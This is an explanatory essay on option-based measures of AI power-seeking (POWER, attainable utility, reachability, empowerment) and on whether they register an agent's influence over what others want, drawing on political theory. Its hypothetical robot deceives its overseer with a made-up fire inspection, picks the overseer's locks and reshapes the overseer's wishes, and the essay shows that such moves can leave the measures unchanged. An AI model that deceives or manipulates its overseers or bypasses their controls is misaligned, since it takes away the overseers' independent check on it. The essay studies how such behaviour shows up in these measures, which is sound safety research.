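# Why option-based measures of power miss influence over what other agents want

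## How the measures work and where other agents appear in them

Option-based measures of power are formulas that score an agent's power by the range of futures the agent could bring about. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Researchers have proposed several of these measures since 2005, including POWER, attainable utility, reachability and empowerment. AI safety researchers use them to predict whether an AI system would tend to take control of its surroundings, and to build penalties that discourage it from doing so.

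People also gain power by changing what others want or believe. A lobbyist who persuades a minister has gained some power, even if no law has changed yet. Researchers disagree about whether option-based measures capture this influence, and about whether they should. Much of the disagreement stems from details of the formulas, especially where a second agent appears in the model.

### The model underneath

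Most of these measures start from a Markov decision process, or MDP, and empowerment fits into one as well. Take a delivery robot in the lobby of a small office building. Three rooms, A, B and C, open off the lobby. On its first move the robot has to enter one of them, and it stays there for good. (The building is an invented illustration, and the arithmetic about it comes from no published source.)

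An MDP has a set of states, here the robot's four possible locations, and a set of actions, here the three doors it can choose. The transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. They depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward function R represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ, so later rewards count for less.

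The optimal value of a state is the most discounted reward that any policy can collect from there, on average:

V(s; R) = max over π of E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s

Suppose the robot's goal gives 0.9 to room A, 0.4 to B, 0.2 to C and nothing to the lobby, with γ = 0.9. Going to A earns 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Going to B earns 3.6 and going to C earns 1.8, so the optimal value of the lobby is 8.1.

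One part of this calculation doesn't depend on the goal: the total discounted time that the robot spends in each state under a given policy. For example, "Go to A" gives 1 unit of time in the lobby, 9 in A and none in B or C. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call this pattern a "visit distribution" in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The feasible set F(s) contains every visit distribution that the agent can produce from state s by choosing its policy. From the lobby, the set has three members, one per room, while from inside room A it has only one, with all 10 units in A.

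The value of a policy is then the discounted time it spends in each state multiplied by that state's reward, summed over the states. The optimal value is the largest such sum among the feasible patterns of time spent across states. It depends on the environment only through which patterns are feasible, and on the goal only through the rewards that weight them.

### POWER

Philosophers have many accounts of what power is. Turner and colleagues adopt the dispositional view, for which they cite the philosopher Faridun Sattarov: power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. An ability can go unused, so on this view an agent has power whether or not it ever exercises it. The optimal value V(s; R) captures the ability to achieve one goal, R. To cover a range of goals, they average it over a fixed probability distribution D of reward functions, and make two corrections:

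POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s; R) − R(s)], with R drawn from D

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets for its current state, which it can't control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into an average per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1. In the lobby, with the goal above, the bracket is 8.1 − 0 and the factor is 0.1/0.9, so the product is 0.9, which is the reward of the best room.

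That makes the robot's POWER easy to work out. Let D give every state an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. For each draw the robot goes to whichever room came out highest, so its POWER in the lobby is the expected maximum of three uniform draws. For n draws, the chance that all of them fall at or below x is xⁿ, and so

expected maximum = 1 − ∫₀¹ xⁿ dx = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

One option gives 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4 and four give 4/5. Each further option adds less than the one before. Going from n to n + 1 options adds 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so the third room adds 1/12 and a fourth would add 1/20. The formula n/(n + 1) holds only under this uniform D and when the agent can reach each of the n states in one step and stay there.

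Turner and colleagues give an example environment in which a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, has POWER 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has POWER 2/3. They also include an in-between case, where the agent can stay or step to a neighbouring state from which it must come straight back, so it can be in the neighbouring state only every other step. The POWER of this state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1.

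A state's POWER depends on D. If D puts all its weight on the goal of being in the shutdown state, then the shutdown state has the highest POWER. The power-seeking theorems in the same paper avoid this problem by comparing many rearrangements of D. The formula also assumes optimal play, so it can overstate an agent's power. Some policy would have any given person buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that person has the power to win.

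Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that replaces the optimal policy with the policy the agent would actually find for each goal. Their example has five end states, two of which are almost impossible to discover. When rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the end states scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6. Learning therefore raises the score even though the environment stays the same.

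### Attainable utility and reachability

Attainable utility is the value that an agent could achieve for a given goal if it pursued that goal from now on. It is V(s; R) again, but without the averaging. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compute it for a finite list of reward functions R₁, R₂, … that the designer supplies. To see what a particular action does to the agent's prospects, they use the value after taking that action once and then playing optimally for Rᵢ:

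Q(s, a; Rᵢ) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′; Rᵢ), summed over next states s′

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) treats the resulting list of numbers as a profile of the agent's attainable utilities, with one entry per goal. Suppose the robot has two goals, "be in A" and "be in C", each worth 1 per step. From the lobby, both have an attainable utility of 9. Once the robot enters A, the first rises to 10 and the second drops to 0.

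The list of goals reflects the everyday intuition that pursuing one goal affects an agent's prospects for others. For example, someone who goes hiking can no longer get to the airport as quickly. "Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation", which gives this example, proposes penalizing AI systems for changing their own attainable utilities. The list does not need to include the correct goal, and the paper's experiments used 30 randomly generated reward functions by default.

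Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers research on both side effects and power, and describes the second as having grown out of the first. Their formulas are also related, since POWER is attainable utility averaged over a distribution of goals, minus the reward for the starting state, and rescaled.

Reachability is simpler. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

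Reach(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y

A state that the agent can reach quickly scores close to 1, and a state that it can never reach scores 0. Room C has reachability 0.9 from the lobby, which is one step away, and 0 from room A. When γ is set to 1, the formula gives the probability that the agent ever reaches the state under the best policy. Krakovna and colleagues show that attainable utility generalises reachability under certain conditions. If the agent has one reward function per state, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and can't return to the state later in the same episode, the attainable utilities equal the reachabilities. The robot's attainable utility for room C is 9, while the room's reachability is 0.9, because the robot stays in C and collects the reward again at every step.

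### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, comes from a different tradition, the application of information theory to organisms and robots. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate it with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, and they can tell this without having a bottle to open or imagining how their lives would go with and without it. Being prepared seems to be valuable in itself, and empowerment is an attempt to quantify it.

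The number is a channel capacity, which is a measure that engineers use for communication lines. Think of the agent's actions as the message it sends and of the later state of the world as the message that arrives. Then

Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), starting from state s

Here A is the agent's action, or a sequence of n actions, and S′ is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between them, the average number of bits an observer learns about A from seeing S′. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(a) the agent could use to choose its actions. The maximizing distribution is used to score the state and doesn't describe how the agent will behave, so empowerment, like POWER, concerns what an agent could do.

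When every action has one certain outcome, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. The robot in the lobby has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If someone locks room C and so removes it from the choices, the robot has 1 bit, and with only one open door, it has 0. If the steering fails and every command sends the robot to a random room, it may still end up in any of the three, but its empowerment is 0 because its actions don't affect where it goes. Its POWER under uniform rewards also falls, from 3/4 to 1/2.

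The choice of sensor affects the result too. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes the sensor in its definition as a matrix that selects which parts of the future state count, because an agent may not care about all of them. If A and B are on the ground floor and C is upstairs, the robot gets 1 bit with a sensor that registers only the floor and 1.58 bits with one that registers its full location.

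Turner and colleagues object that empowerment also requires choosing a number of steps n, and that this choice can be arbitrary. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether n is even or odd, so it does not converge as n grows. In another, two states always have equal empowerment although one gives the agent more control over the path it takes. They add that measuring the capacity from actions to whole trajectories might fix this. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a measure of this kind in which the agent can also react to what it observes along the way, though the measure still needs a fixed time window.

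### What part goals play

The common description of all these measures as averages over many possible goals is accurate only for POWER. Each reward function drawn from D is a goal the robot itself might have, not a description of what anyone else in the building wants. Attainable utility uses a fixed list of goals for the agent, reachability takes one target state at a time, and empowerment uses no goals.

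| Measure | Goals in the formula | Lobby, all doors open | Lobby, C locked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POWER (uniform rewards) | a distribution over the agent's possible goals | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Attainable utility of "be in C" | a fixed list | 9 | 0 |
| Reachability of C | one target state at a time | 0.9 | 0 |
| Empowerment (one step) | none | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |

Empowerment does not depend on a person's goals, and an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues shows why this matters in practice. A person has one of four possible goals, and an assistant robot can arrange their surroundings in two ways. In the first, the person can flip any of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals, but every route to a goal is blocked. Over three steps, this gives 9 bits of empowerment. In the second, the switches are frozen but the person can reach all four goals, which gives about 3.7 bits.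 An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the first arrangement.

The measures all depend on what the agent can reach. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, makes this precise with a slightly different feasible set, which also records the agent's actions and allows it to randomise. One situation gives at least as much power as another if its feasible set contains the other's, or equivalently, if its optimal value is at least as high for every possible goal. Oberman describes POWER and empowerment as two ways of reducing a feasible set to a single number while respecting this order.

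The order leaves many pairs unranked, and the measures can rank those pairs differently. For example, the order doesn't rank a lobby with only C open against a lobby with only A and B open, because neither set of options contains the other. The second lobby has higher POWER under uniform rewards (2/3 against 1/2) and higher empowerment (1 bit against 0), but the attainable utility of "be in C" is 9 in the first lobby and 0 in the second.

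Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, develops a similar idea using finite decision trees, without the discounting and state-by-state rewards of MDPs. On this account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney grants that "power" in everyday use can also mean the ability to get what one wants. But the measure is meant to predict the behaviour of agents whose goals are unknown, and it would be no use for this if it varied with the agent's goals.

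### Two places for another agent

None of the four formulas has a term for a second agent. POWER was first defined for a single agent, and Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* later extended it to several. An ordinary MDP can represent other people only through its transition probabilities or its state.

Add an overseer to the building, who holds the keys. The simplest treatment is to fold the overseer into the transition probabilities. Write π_o(b | s) for the chance that the overseer does b in state s, and P(s′ | s, a, b) for the chance that the two actions together lead to s′. The robot then faces

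T(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_o(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the overseer's actions b

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this construction to measure a person's empowerment, treating the robot as part of the environment. Suppose the overseer leaves C unlocked 80% of the time, and a robot that finds it locked has to go to A instead. Then the action "go to C" leads to C with probability 0.8 and to A with probability 0.2. The reachability of C drops from 0.9 to 0.72, and the attainable utility of "be in C" drops from 9 to 7.2. Both measures would give the same values if the overseer were replaced by a door that sticks 20% of the time.

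Many of the test environments in this literature treat people this way. One, from Krakovna and colleagues, is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant where a hungry customer eats any dish that reaches the end of the belt. The environment models the customer as a rule about what happens to sushi. In the conservative-agency paper, Turner and colleagues refer to humans as agents "implicitly present in the environment". *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) calls the resulting model the "single agent projection", in which one agent plans assuming that all the others follow a default policy. Its main attraction is that it saves computation.

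An agent treated as part of the environment can still respond to what the robot does. The overseer's rule can depend on the state, so it can include locking C whenever the robot has left a mess in the lobby, provided that the state records the mess. The rule itself has to stay fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026) concludes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating other agents as part of the environment is exact as long as their policies are frozen, but fails when they are all learning and changing at once.

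The alternative is to include the changing part of the other agent in the state, which then has two components, (x, θ). The physical outcome x, here the robot's location, excludes everyone's desires and beliefs. The goal state θ represents what the overseer currently wants or believes. The transition probabilities P(x′, θ′ | x, θ, a) cover both components, so an action can change θ as well as x. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) models people this way, with one variable for a person's beliefs and another for their preferences, and the AI system's actions influence both.

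Oberman gives a worked-out model of the same form, although the variable in it is a person's reliance on advice and not their goals, which Oberman leaves for future work. A fraction ε of the person's behaviour follows an AI adviser's messages, and each message m changes that fraction:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(m)(1 − ε)

Here η(m) is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. With illustrative values of δ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, someone who starts out following 10% of the advice follows 27% after one message and about 39% after two. If ε were a constant, the adviser could use the person's reliance but not increase it.

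In the building, let θ be the set of rooms that the overseer wants the robot to have access to, and suppose the overseer unlocks exactly those rooms. If θ = {A}, for example, only the door to A opens. Before leaving the lobby, the robot can also send the overseer a message that may change θ. This is still an MDP, because the next location and the next θ depend only on the current ones and the robot's action. All four formulas therefore still apply, but the modeller must now decide whether to define the reward functions, target states and sensor on the whole state (x, θ) or only on the physical outcome x.

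## The view that the measures miss power over what others want

If the modeller defines goals on the physical outcome alone, the robot can earn reward for where it is but not for what the overseer wants. It could then transform the overseer's wishes without changing its own measured power. On one view, this is a defect in the measures, because shaping what other people want is a form of power, and perhaps the most effective one. The case for this view combines an argument from political science with a short mathematical one.

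### From winning arguments to shaping wants

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. The drivers would have done so anyway, so nobody would say that Dahl had power over them. But a policeman has power over drivers when he makes them turn at a junction where they would normally go straight on. On Dahl's test, the more A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do, the more power A has over B.

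Dahl turned this into a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that B does x if A takes some action, and p₂ the probability that B does x if A doesn't. The amount of A's power over B, with respect to x and by means of that action, is

M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M is 0. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. M is 0 whenever B's behaviour is statistically independent of what A does.

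Dahl then studied who held power in New Haven. Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl, in *Who Governs?* (1961), examined decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and ranked people by how often they got their proposals adopted or blocked other people's. The most influential people differed from one issue to the next, which counted against the idea that a single elite ruled the city.

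Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that a tally of decisions omits the issues that never come up for decision. People with power can use the rules of procedure, or reinforce values that suit them, to confine politics to questions that don't threaten them. Bachrach and Baratz called this nondecision-making. They still thought that an investigator had to find some conflict, even if only grievances that had never been heard. Where there were no grievances, they presumed that people agreed, and suggested that only a philosopher could take the question further.

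In *Power*, first published in 1974, the sociologist Steven Lukes (2005) rejects that presumption. People may have no grievances because someone has shaped their perceptions, beliefs and preferences, so that they see their place in society as natural or can't imagine an alternative. Lukes suggests that "the supreme exercise of power" is to get others to have the desires one wants them to have. This is so effective because it prevents conflict from arising. It can be done through ordinary means such as control of information, the mass media and upbringing.

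In the building, a tally of decisions would count the case where the robot wins an open argument with the overseer about unlocking room C. Bachrach and Baratz would add the case where the robot keeps access off the agenda of the weekly staff meeting. Lukes would add the case where talking with the robot has made the overseer want every door open, so they no longer disagree.

It is hard to show that this has happened in a real society. Lukes discussed Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in Gary, Indiana, where steelworkers put up with poisonous air. Baldwin replies that Lukes assumed there was no trade-off between pollution and unemployment. If cleaner air would have meant fewer jobs, the workers may have cared more about the jobs. This is a serious problem for a historian, but it doesn't arise in a formal model, where the modeller specifies how each message changes the overseer's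 goal state θ.

Lukes has also withdrawn part of the original claim. The 1974 text defined power as affecting someone in a way contrary to their interests. In the second edition, Lukes calls this a mistake because people can be powerful by serving others' interests, and because power is a capacity that its holder may never use. Both corrections bring Lukes closer to the dispositional view behind POWER. They also mean the complaint about option-based measures doesn't depend on the overseer being harmed.

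Baldwin argues that Dahl's 1957 definition of power already covers shaped wants, because if A changes what B wants and B acts on it, B does something that B would not otherwise have done. Lukes conceded this in 2015, but maintained that the research in New Haven had not been guided by so broad a concept. Baldwin reads the critics as objecting to the tally of successful proposals and vetoes rather than to the definition, and that tally was only one of six measures of influence in Dahl's book.

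Option-based measures can have the same gap between the definition and the calculation. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which in ordinary language could include having a devoted overseer. But if every reward function in the distribution D concerns the robot's location, the calculation leaves that goal out.

### Why the score stays the same

*Automatic Authorities* (2024), a chapter on power and AI, distinguishes "power to" bring about results from "power over" someone, which is a relation between two parties. In one of its examples of power over, a person gives someone evidence that revealing corporate secrets would benefit society, which changes what the recipient believes and wants. Dahl's M measures power over, while the option-based measures measure power to, because their input is what a single agent can bring about. They count the agent's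 influence over others only as a means to bring about results.

Suppose the robot is in the same place in two situations, but the overseer has goal state θ in one and θ′ in the other. The feasible sets F(θ) and F(θ′) contain the patterns of discounted time that the robot could spend in the various locations from then on, ignoring the overseer's wants and any messages the robot sends. Attainable utility is a maximum over the feasible set, and POWER is an average of such maxima. If F(θ) = F(θ′), changing the overseer's goal state from θ to θ′ therefore changes neither measure.

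The argument needs a slightly stronger premise for reachability and empowerment, because reachability depends on when the robot arrives somewhere and empowerment depends on where it is after a fixed number of steps. These two measures also stay the same if the robot can produce the same histories of locations, with the same probabilities, under θ and θ′. The building meets this condition whenever the same doors are open under both.

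Option-based measures can miss influence over what others want even without POWER's averaging over goals. Critics of the power-seeking theorems have often objected to the choice of D, but Oberman's ordering compares feasible sets by inclusion and needs no distribution over goals. Let m be any measure that respects this order, so that a set never scores lower than a set it contains. If F(θ) and F(θ′) are equal, each contains the other, so m(F(θ)) ≥ m(F(θ′)) and m(F(θ′)) ≥ m(F(θ)), and the two scores are equal. Giving more weight to some goals, taking the worst case instead of the average, or dropping goals altogether makes no difference.

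A measure that respects the order also cannot score a change of goals as a gain if the change shrinks the feasible set, so that F(θ′) lies inside F(θ). This holds even if the change gave the agent everything it wanted.

Oberman relates the political scientists' accounts of power to a model of a person and an AI adviser. Dahl's test corresponds to the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. Agenda control corresponds to a reduction in what the person can guarantee for themselves. Lukes's shaping of wants would change the person's utility function, which the model holds fixed.

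The result also holds in Tarsney's decision trees, where each position offers the agent a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility values a position by its best lottery. If two positions offer the same lotteries, every such agent values them equally, whatever its goals. If the final outcomes are purely physical, the overseer's state of mind can affect a position's value only by changing which lotteries it offers.

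Measures designed for other purposes have the same structure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a measure of a person's power that starts from how well the person could attain each of their possible goals. One axiom, neutrality, requires the measure to depend only on how those levels of attainment are distributed, and another requires it to rise strictly with each level. The measure is therefore the same for the same levels, whether the person reached them by persuasion, force or luck.

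*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), a paper in mechanism design (the study of rules for collective decisions), measures a player's power by taking the other players' preferences as given and varying only the player's own. It also discusses the voting theorists Felsenthal and Machover's notion of "a priori power", which can be calculated as the expected size of the player's menu of options given a probability distribution over the others' preferences. Suppose the overseer is equally likely to want to open one room or three. The robot's expected menu is then two rooms, and it's still two after the robot persuades a reluctant overseer to open all three. The option-based measures at least change after that persuasion, because they depend on the robot's actual situation.

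### Four cases in the building

To work out scores, the example needs a fixed order of events. The robot begins in the lobby with one preparatory move, in which it can send a message, pick the locks or do nothing. The overseer unlocks whichever rooms θ contains. The robot then enters an open room and stays there. All the scores are for the moment just after the preparatory move, and D is the same uniform distribution as before, whatever anyone wants. (As before, the arithmetic comes from no published source.)

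A vetoing overseer wants the robot parked in room C and opens only that room. The robot then has one possible outcome, so its POWER is 1/2 and its empowerment is 0 bits. The 1/2 doesn't reflect any control, since the robot has no choice to make. Oberman objects to POWER partly because an agent that receives plenty of reward whatever it does will have a high score. A permissive overseer opens all three rooms, which returns the robot's POWER to 3/4 and its empowerment to 1.58 bits.

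The table compares five things the robot might do, assuming that every message is certain to work and that the people involved would not have changed their minds otherwise. The last column applies Dahl's M to what the other person does as a result. Dahl restricted the idea to relations among people, so applying it to a robot extends it slightly.

| What the robot does | POWER | Empowerment | Dahl's M |
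| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talks a visitor without keys out of a medical career | no change | no change | 1 |
| Honestly persuades a vetoing overseer to permit | 1/2 → 3/4 | 0 → 1.58 bits | 1 |
| Picks the locks while the overseer still vetoes | 1/2 → 3/4 | 0 → 1.58 bits | 0 |
| Lies to a vetoing overseer, who then permits | 1/2 → 3/4 | 0 → 1.58 bits | 1 |
| Turns a permissive overseer into a zealot for room A | 3/4 → 1/2 | 1.58 → 0 bits | 1 |

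A medical student is waiting in the lobby, with no keys and no say over the doors. The robot persuades the student to abandon medicine and enter a monastery. This changes the course of the student's life, but the same doors are open as before, so every measure that respects Oberman's order scores the change as exactly zero. This is the purest case for the view because the robot influences only what the student wants.

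The zero depends on what counts as an outcome. Here the physical outcome is only the robot's location. If it also included where the student lived, the robot's ability to bring about "student in the monastery" would count towards its score. A modeller could also let the reward functions range over goal states directly. The example therefore shows that influence over wants adds nothing to the score until it affects an outcome on the modeller's list, but not that every possible list leaves the influence out.

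The robot gets the same three rooms whether it persuades the overseer or picks the locks, so the scores match. Turner and colleagues compare how power-seeking actions are by the expected POWER of the states they lead to, and by that definition the two moves are equally power-seeking. Dahl's M separates them completely, because persuasion gets the overseer to unlock rooms that would otherwise have stayed shut, while lock-picking doesn't get the overseer to do anything.

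How much this matters depends on what the score is for. Treating the two moves alike is fine for finding out which rooms the robot might enter, but it hides whether the overseer is still an independent check on the robot. The two moves could also score differently if the robot had to come back the next day. An overseer who found the locks picked might change them overnight, while one who now wanted the doors open would not. The feasible sets would then differ, and a measure with a long enough horizon could score persuasion higher.

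Suppose the robot wants to fetch a parcel from room A. It can tell the overseer so, or it can invent a fire inspection that requires every door to be open. If both approaches lead to the same open doors, option-based measures give them the same score. This case is weaker evidence for the view than the bystander case, because Dahl's M, which measures power over other people, is also 1 for both. Replacing "power to" with "power over" would therefore not be enough to distinguish deception from honest argument.

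**The zealot.** Suppose the robot's actual goal is to get into room A, and the overseer is permissive. The robot persuades the overseer to care about A as much as the robot does, so the overseer now keeps A open at all times and locks B and C, which it sees as distractions. In Lukes's terms the robot has done very well, because the overseer has acquired exactly the desire the robot wanted it to have. Yet POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2, and empowerment falls from 1.58 bits to 0.

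The scores could hardly have gone up. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can never exceed the expected reward of the best state in the environment, and that it reaches this ceiling when the agent can get to every state in one step and stay there. In the building, the robot has to end up in one of three rooms, so the corresponding ceiling is 3/4. The robot already reaches it under a permissive overseer, so any further change in what the overseer wants can only lower the score or leave it the same. Oberman's order gives the same answer, because {A} lies inside {A, B, C}. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* requires power to rise strictly with each attainable goal, so if the robot took the person's place in its formula, going from {A, B, C} to {A} would also be a loss.

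A defender of POWER can say that the fall is correct, because the robot has lost access to two rooms and a robot that wanted B would be worse off. The attainable utility of "be in A", the robot's actual goal, is 9 before and after, so this measure shows no loss. It also shows no gain, which is right in this version because the robot could already walk into A.

A small change to the example gives the robot something to gain. Suppose that the permissive overseer is forgetful and leaves A locked 20% of the time, in which case a robot heading for A has to settle for B. The attainable utility of "be in A" is then 7.2, as it was for room C when the overseer sometimes left that locked. A zealot never forgets, so converting the overseer raises it to 9. To find the robot's POWER before the conversion, let a, b and c be the rewards of the three rooms. Heading for A is worth 0.8a + 0.2b on average,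 and the robot's best choice between heading for A and heading for B is worth

Y = b + 0.8 × max(a − b, 0)

The robot compares Y with c. For a given Y, the average of the larger of the two is (1 + Y²)/2, because c is uniform between 0 and 1. The average of Y² is about 0.453, so

POWER = (1 + 0.453)/2 ≈ 0.73

The conversion lowers POWER from 0.73 to 0.5 but makes the robot more certain of getting what it wants. The measures can disagree here because neither feasible set contains the other. With the forgetful overseer, the robot cannot reach A for certain, and with the zealot it cannot reach B or C. So when an agent gains a reliable ally but loses options it had no use for, POWER falls and the attainable utility of its actual goal rises.

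### Whether a zero score is a mistake

The argument so far establishes what the measures count, but calling the result a defect also requires the view that influence over wants is itself power, whatever it leads to. Dahl's definition supports this view because it requires only that B acts differently, not that A benefits. Lukes supports it less clearly than the phrase about the supreme exercise of power suggests. The people Lukes describes shape others' wants to keep their own position, so a measure that tracked their position for long enough would pick up much of what they gain.

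Other work on persuasion also tends to treat it as a means to something else. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who can enact a policy only if enough citizens support it. In the past, elites mostly had to work with existing opinion, because schools, broadcasting and propaganda change it slowly and imprecisely. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, public preferences become closer to something elites can choose. This is a good reason not to treat other people's goals as a fixed part of the environment. But the elites in the model care about opinion because it determines which policies they can pass, and an option-based measure could include those policies as physical outcomes.

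In *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues (2025) describe social power partly as the ability to attract others' attention. Using active inference, a theory in which agents act to reduce uncertainty, they argue that simple narratives spread because they make the world seem more predictable. A narrative that people absorb can guide what they do without their being fully aware of it, much as Lukes describes. But this account counts the attention of people who can help bring about the policies that the powerful person wants. The medical student in the lobby can't help the robot with anything, so on this account too the student's conversion would seem to add little to the robot's power.

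## The view that influence counts only through the outcomes it makes reachable

Some political theorists would accept the zero score for the medical student because they understand power as the ability to bring about outcomes. In their view, changing someone's mind is one way to do that, along with paying them, threatening them or picking their locks, so a measure that scores all of these by their results is working correctly.

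### A devoted overseer as a vehicle of power

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), Peter Morriss argued that power is always an ability. He drew on the philosopher Anthony Kenny's distinction between an ability, its exercise and its vehicle. Whisky's ability to intoxicate, for example, is exercised when someone gets drunk on it, and its vehicle is the alcohol that produces the effect. According to Morriss, people commit the "exercise fallacy" when they equate power with the occasions when someone uses it, and the "vehicle fallacy" when they equate it with the resources it rests on.

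A defender of option-based measures can accuse the critics of the vehicle fallacy, which is confusing a power with whatever gives an agent that power. On this view, an overseer who wants whatever the robot wants is a resource, like a set of keys. The robot's power consists in the rooms it can enter, and adding to the measure because the overseer is devoted would count the same power twice.

Keith Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, argues that the vehicle fallacy is not a fallacy if one measures resources relationally. The power of money depends on how much money other people have. Likewise, influence over the overseer is very valuable if nobody else can open the doors, and worthless if the robot has its own keys. This helps the critics less than it might seem to, because a relational measure of a resource still has to refer to what the resource lets its owner do.

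Morriss also distinguished ability from "ableness". A poor person who can chew and digest caviar has the ability to eat it, but lacks the ableness because they can't afford any. Option-based measures measure ableness, since they start from the agent's actual situation, including what the overseer currently wants.

### The persuadable overseer as a lever

Formally, the defence is that the robot's options before it speaks include everything it could do after each message it might send. If the effect of each message is certain, the feasible set before speaking is the union of the feasible sets after each message. Staying silent is always possible, so an ability to persuade can enlarge this set but never shrink it. How much persuading the overseer adds to the robot's score depends on what the overseer can bring about.

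Take the vetoing overseer, who opens only room C, and suppose that a message turns this overseer permissive with probability q. (The arithmetic about the building in this section again comes from no published source.) The robot's expected POWER just after sending the message is

q × 3/4 + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2 + q/4

With q = 0.6, the attempt raises expected POWER from 0.5 to 0.65. If A and B were already open and a caretaker held only the key to C, persuading the caretaker would add q/12, or 0.05. Persuading the student adds nothing, because the student controls no doors. The calculation therefore ranks people by how much the robot would gain from persuading them, which helps predict whom it will try to persuade.

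This also makes sense of the zealot, who keeps room A open and locks the others. Without the option of converting the forgetful overseer, the robot had a POWER of about 0.73. If we score the robot before it decides whether to speak, and ignore the step that the message takes, its POWER is 3/4, because it can get A for certain by converting the overseer and can still choose B or C by staying silent. Being able to create a zealot therefore raises the score slightly, even though doing so lowers it to 1/2. Similarly, a person who spends money on a house has fewer options afterwards, but we don't conclude that the money gave them no power.

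Tarsney treats self-preservation, resources, information and better reasoning in much the same way, as things that increase an agent's power to achieve its goals. Influence over other people fits easily on this list.

### Telling power from luck

A robot with a friendly overseer may have done nothing to make the overseer friendly. Brian Barry addressed cases like this in his article "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?". *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) reports that Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you do try. An actor has more power the wider the range of opposing preferences against which they are decisive.

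Suppose the overseer opens room A unprompted on half of all days, and agrees to open it on 60% of the other days if the robot asks. The robot's luck is 0.5. If it asks whenever it needs to, its chance of getting in is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so its decisiveness is 0.3. Skill at persuasion therefore counts as power on Barry's account, while the overseer's existing goodwill counts as luck. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

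Dowding defines power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in what other people prefer. Dowding also defines a narrower notion, social power, as the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives in order to bring about outcomes, so even this kind of power over others is defined in terms of outcomes.

Standard POWER doesn't distinguish power from luck. Suppose one robot has a permissive overseer and can't persuade anyone, while another has a vetoing overseer whom it can always persuade. Before either robot speaks, both can reach all three rooms, so both score 3/4. To apply Dowding's idea, average each robot's score over an overseer who is equally likely to start out vetoing or permissive. The unpersuasive robot now scores (1/2 + 3/4)/2 = 5/8, while the persuasive one still scores 3/4. For the critics,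 this is an improvement because it gives credit for the ability to change minds while still counting only rooms.

The averaging assumes that the overseer's starting preferences are independent of the robot. Lukes and Haglund dispute this assumption in politics. Dowding calls capitalists "systematically lucky" because governments that need votes tend to serve their interests without their having to act. But chance is a poor explanation when outcomes match people's interests year after year. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians simply by running their businesses, and influence public opinion through the mass media.

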